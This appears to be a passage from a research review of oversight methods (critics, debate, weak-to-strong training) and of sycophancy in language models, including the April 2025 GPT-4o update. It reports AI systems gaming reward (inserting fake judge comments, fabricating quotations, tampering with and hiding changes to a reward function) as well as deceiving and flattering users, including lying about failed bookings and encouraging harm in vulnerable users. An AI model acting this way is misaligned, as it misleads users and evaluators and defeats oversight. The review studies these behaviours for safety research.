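Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of the five pairs of models they tested, adding a critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with input only from the model that wrote the answer, and the judge's rejections of correct answers barely increased. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The study tested finished models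 and did not train them for approval.

Research on weak-to-strong generalization starts from the assumption that some errors will get through. Burns and others (2023) introduced the method, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes in three steps. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, use its imperfect answers to train a larger one, and train another copy of the larger model on correct answers for comparison. The measure of success is

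performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

The student is the larger model trained on imperfect answers, and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Burns and others found that weak supervision can bring out much of a stronger model's capability, so a student need not inherit all its supervisor's mistakes. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) later reported larger gains when the two models were closer in size. That is discouraging if people are eventually to supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

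Burns and others trained their students to imitate a fixed set of labels, not to win approval. Such a student may copy errors in the labels, but it cannot try new answers and learn which ones fool the supervisor, as a model trained with reinforcement learning can.

### Debate, with and without training for approval

In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The opponent's attacks are meant to make a false argument easier to see through. Khan and others (2024) tested this on QuALITY passages that the judge could not see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates between strong models in that study helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Khan and others came closer to testing approval-seeking systems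 than the early work on critics did, but they selected persuasive arguments from existing models and did not train a model to produce them. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so part of the benefit may come from the debaters quoting the evidence.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would have given 50%. A conversation with a single adviser, which the researchers used to represent ordinary RLHF feedback, brought no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debaters had instructions to defend their side but no training to win.

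In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate against a model that was learning to win approval. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human evaluator. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker Gemini model, and set aside the correct answers to check the results.

Without debate, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By the time training was 30% complete, the policy was inserting comments written as if by the judge or a critic into about 90% of its solutions. The judge's reasoning meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as in standard RLHF, led to reward hacking even sooner.

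In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was one minus the solver's. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. It stayed near that peak as training continued. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because in real use nobody would have the correct answers needed to know when to stop training.

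However, the critic also found weaknesses in the judge. In early trials it won almost every exchange by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic often made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, though the reply depended on capital letters and accusations. The researchers think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. They also warn that persuasive falsehoods may be harder to detect outside mathematics. Every judge was an AI model, so the experiment does not show whether debate would protect human evaluators from a system trained on their approval.

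## Evidence of sycophancy in ratings, simulations and deployed chatbots

Most of the experiments on misleading outputs used AI judges or small groups of hired evaluators. Researchers can study sycophancy on a larger scale because developers have released large sets of human ratings and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

### Model size and training stage

Perez and others (2022) ran an early test of Anthropic's models in which a user stated a view and then asked multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy or language research. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger models in that work, up to 52 billion parameters, were more sycophantic, and that RLHF did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. Only the RLHF finding bears directly on the effect of human ratings.

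Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the same questions on the PaLM family of models. Increasing model size from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised agreement with the user by 19.8%, and a further increase to 540 billion added another 10.0%. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on worked examples of tasks, raised agreement in the smallest model by 26.0%. Neither change involves rewards from human ratings, so RLHF cannot be the only source of sycophancy. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at identifying which option fits the user's view, and that instruction tuning may not teach a model to distinguish opinions from instructions.

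Those questions had no correct answers, so the team also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Every instruction-tuned model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to agree with a sum, the models tended to agree too, though they could have answered correctly, as could the chatbot in the shopping experiment.

### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause of sycophancy in human ratings. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic in realistic tasks. For example, when a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

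The team then took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature mattered:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ)).

Here φᵢ is 1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. The formula works like the one for reward models, but uses readable features instead of a neural network's score. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

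Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of the crowdworkers' choices, though they also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. By the amplification formula, even a 56 to 44 preference for agreement would raise a policy's rate of agreement from 50% to about 77% at β = 5.

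But agreement is often the right response. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. An AI grader judged whether each user claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

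| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right, which weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model trained mostly on valid claims might still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

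The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying because users there clearly favoured agreement with moral claims that the grader considered invalid. They were judging answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues conjectured would worsen the bias. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions to raters, so the comparison cannot show that self-interest caused the difference.

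### Persuasive falsehoods and the reward model

Sharma and colleagues also tested how agreeable falsehoods fare against corrections. They collected 266 misconceptions and prompted a Claude model to write 4,096 sycophantic answers endorsing each one. For each misconception, they kept the answer that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored sycophantic answers above brief corrections 95% of the time. The brief corrections gave no explanation, so part of that figure may reflect higher scores for detail. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than sycophantic answers, but the sycophantic answers still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

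Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The human test therefore shows that falsehoods can persuade some raters, but not that RLHF produces such falsehoods, because the researchers asked for them and selected the most convincing. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, as a real user might, which probably made them better judges.

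Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection from up to 32 responses made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model began to repeat users' mistakes about poems more often, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether the user claimed to like them.

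Claude 2 provides stronger evidence that human ratings failed to remove sycophancy than that they created it. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed, but a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it. The team also had reward models choose among 4,096 answers from the deliberately sycophantic Claude model. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers that Claude 2's reward model chose were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

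### Simulated users who reward manipulation

A policy usually has little information about a hired rater, but a chatbot's users reveal things about themselves as they talk. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy can learn to exploit what users reveal. They started with a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, language models playing users talked to the policy and gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers then trained the policy on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

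The four settings were therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions. At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded harmful behaviour, and the policy learned it within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it encouraged violence, theft and drug use when users wanted encouragement. When the booking tool failed without users seeing it, the policy learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

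Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. Background text portrayed these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving the rest appropriate advice. It did the same when the text did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

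The amplification formula helps explain why the vulnerable users got bad answers even though they were only 2% of users. It applies to each prompt separately, so if the model can tell from the prompt what kind of user is speaking, good feedback from the other 98% does little to correct the answers given to the 2%. Average results can also look good while a few people receive terrible advice. In the 2% experiment, the trained policy scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

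The researchers tried two safeguards:

- **Extra safety training:** They mixed standard safety data into each round, in some runs making up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the policy's scores on the public tests.
- **Filtering:** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it judged harmful before the policy could learn from them. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the policy stopped lying about successful bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, which was harder to detect.

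The study's main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour. They had no real users, and they concede that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic. The experiment shows that a policy can learn through training to find and exploit users who reward harmful behaviour, if such users exist and reveal themselves, but not how many there are. The researchers also note that such targeting would be harder with paid raters, because the policy usually has no information about them.

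Training on sycophancy may also make other kinds of reward hacking more likely. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Denison and others trained models in a purpose-built series of environments that began with simple reward hacks such as sycophancy. A model later tampered with its own reward function. It did so in only 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven, according to DailyAI's *AI models can cheat, lie, and game the system for rewards*. The lower count in Turner's essay appears to come from the same experiment.

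### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong in unusual detail. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. On the night of 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

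The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that such ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account also lists fresher data and changes to how memory was used among the likely causes. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not report results for the same update without the thumbs data, so the effect of user feedback cannot be isolated from this case.

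Several checks before the release failed to stop it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on small groups of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It chose to trust the users' positive response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

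The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they relied partly on the kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. If training makes a model's answers more pleasing but less sound, a test of how much they please people will show an improvement. The testers' judgement was more useful because it did not depend on the same ratings.

People outside OpenAI also noticed the problem quickly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts users' complaints that the model had become obsequious, and the newsletter Interconnects described a "reasonable yet huge backlash". This counts against a strong version of the thesis, in which people cannot tell that a system is exploiting them. Some users who gave a thumbs-up may have recognised the flattery and enjoyed it. But the change was extreme and sudden, and a milder or more gradual one might have lasted longer. Obvious flattery is also easier to recognise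 than a false answer that the user cannot check.

### Trust in sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, studied advice on personal problems. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, where the models endorsed the user's actions 48 percentage points more often than people did.
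- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature. The models endorsed 47% of those on which they took a clear position.

The article's headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. In the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models' rates on the general advice questions average about 87%, compared with 39% for people. The models' average is 48 percentage points higher than the human rate, and more than twice as high. The figure of 49 matches the rounded average of 48, 51 and 47, although the article does not explain the calculation.

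These percentages leave out responses with no explicit verdict, which made up 57% to 86% of answers to the general advice questions, depending on the model. When the team counted explicit endorsements as a share of all responses, nine of the 11 models still endorsed users' actions more often than people did. In the Reddit comparison, the human rate is 0% because the researchers selected only posts that the community had condemned, so any disagreement with the community would count as sycophancy. None of the three tests compared models before and after RLHF.

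The team also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a response that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

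After the live conversation, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends in other ways. They nevertheless rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In one of the imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but the advice influenced their judgements just as much.

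The experiments had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral answers as approval. Participants may therefore have preferred the approving chatbot partly because they disliked being condemned. Nobody established who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, so being more willing to apologize was not necessarily better in every case. The experiments still suggest that ratings collected straight after a conversation can favour advice that makes people less willing to consider their own faults. They do not show how much training on those ratings would change a model, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic.

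### Reducing sycophancy

Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy without collecting more human ratings. They took 17 public datasets with known answers and turned the entries into true or false claims, such as the claim that a film review was positive. They added a user who agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, and trained the model to give the correct answer regardless. They removed claims that the model could not already judge correctly, because it might learn only to guess on those.

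After this training, the models repeated users' opinions 4.7 to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer. The larger models also rejected almost all the false sums, even when the user endorsed them, but the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with every one. The training took only 20 minutes to six hours on Google's specialised chips, but it relies on claims with known answers, which are rare in personal advice. The experiments by Williams and colleagues also show that a model can score better on a sycophancy test while still behaving harmfully in ways the test does not cover.

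After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which has a similar aim to the delayed ratings that helped in the shopping experiment.

Replacing human raters with AI judges does not necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model with grading rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common with the rubrics that emphasized the values than with those that suppressed them. The researchers had selected values likely to increase sycophancy, and emphasizing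 randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

The largest effect in the Meta study came from personalization, with no further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation containing personal details also raised it, even when the details belonged to someone else. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced it, so prompt length does not explain the increase. OpenAI had also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.
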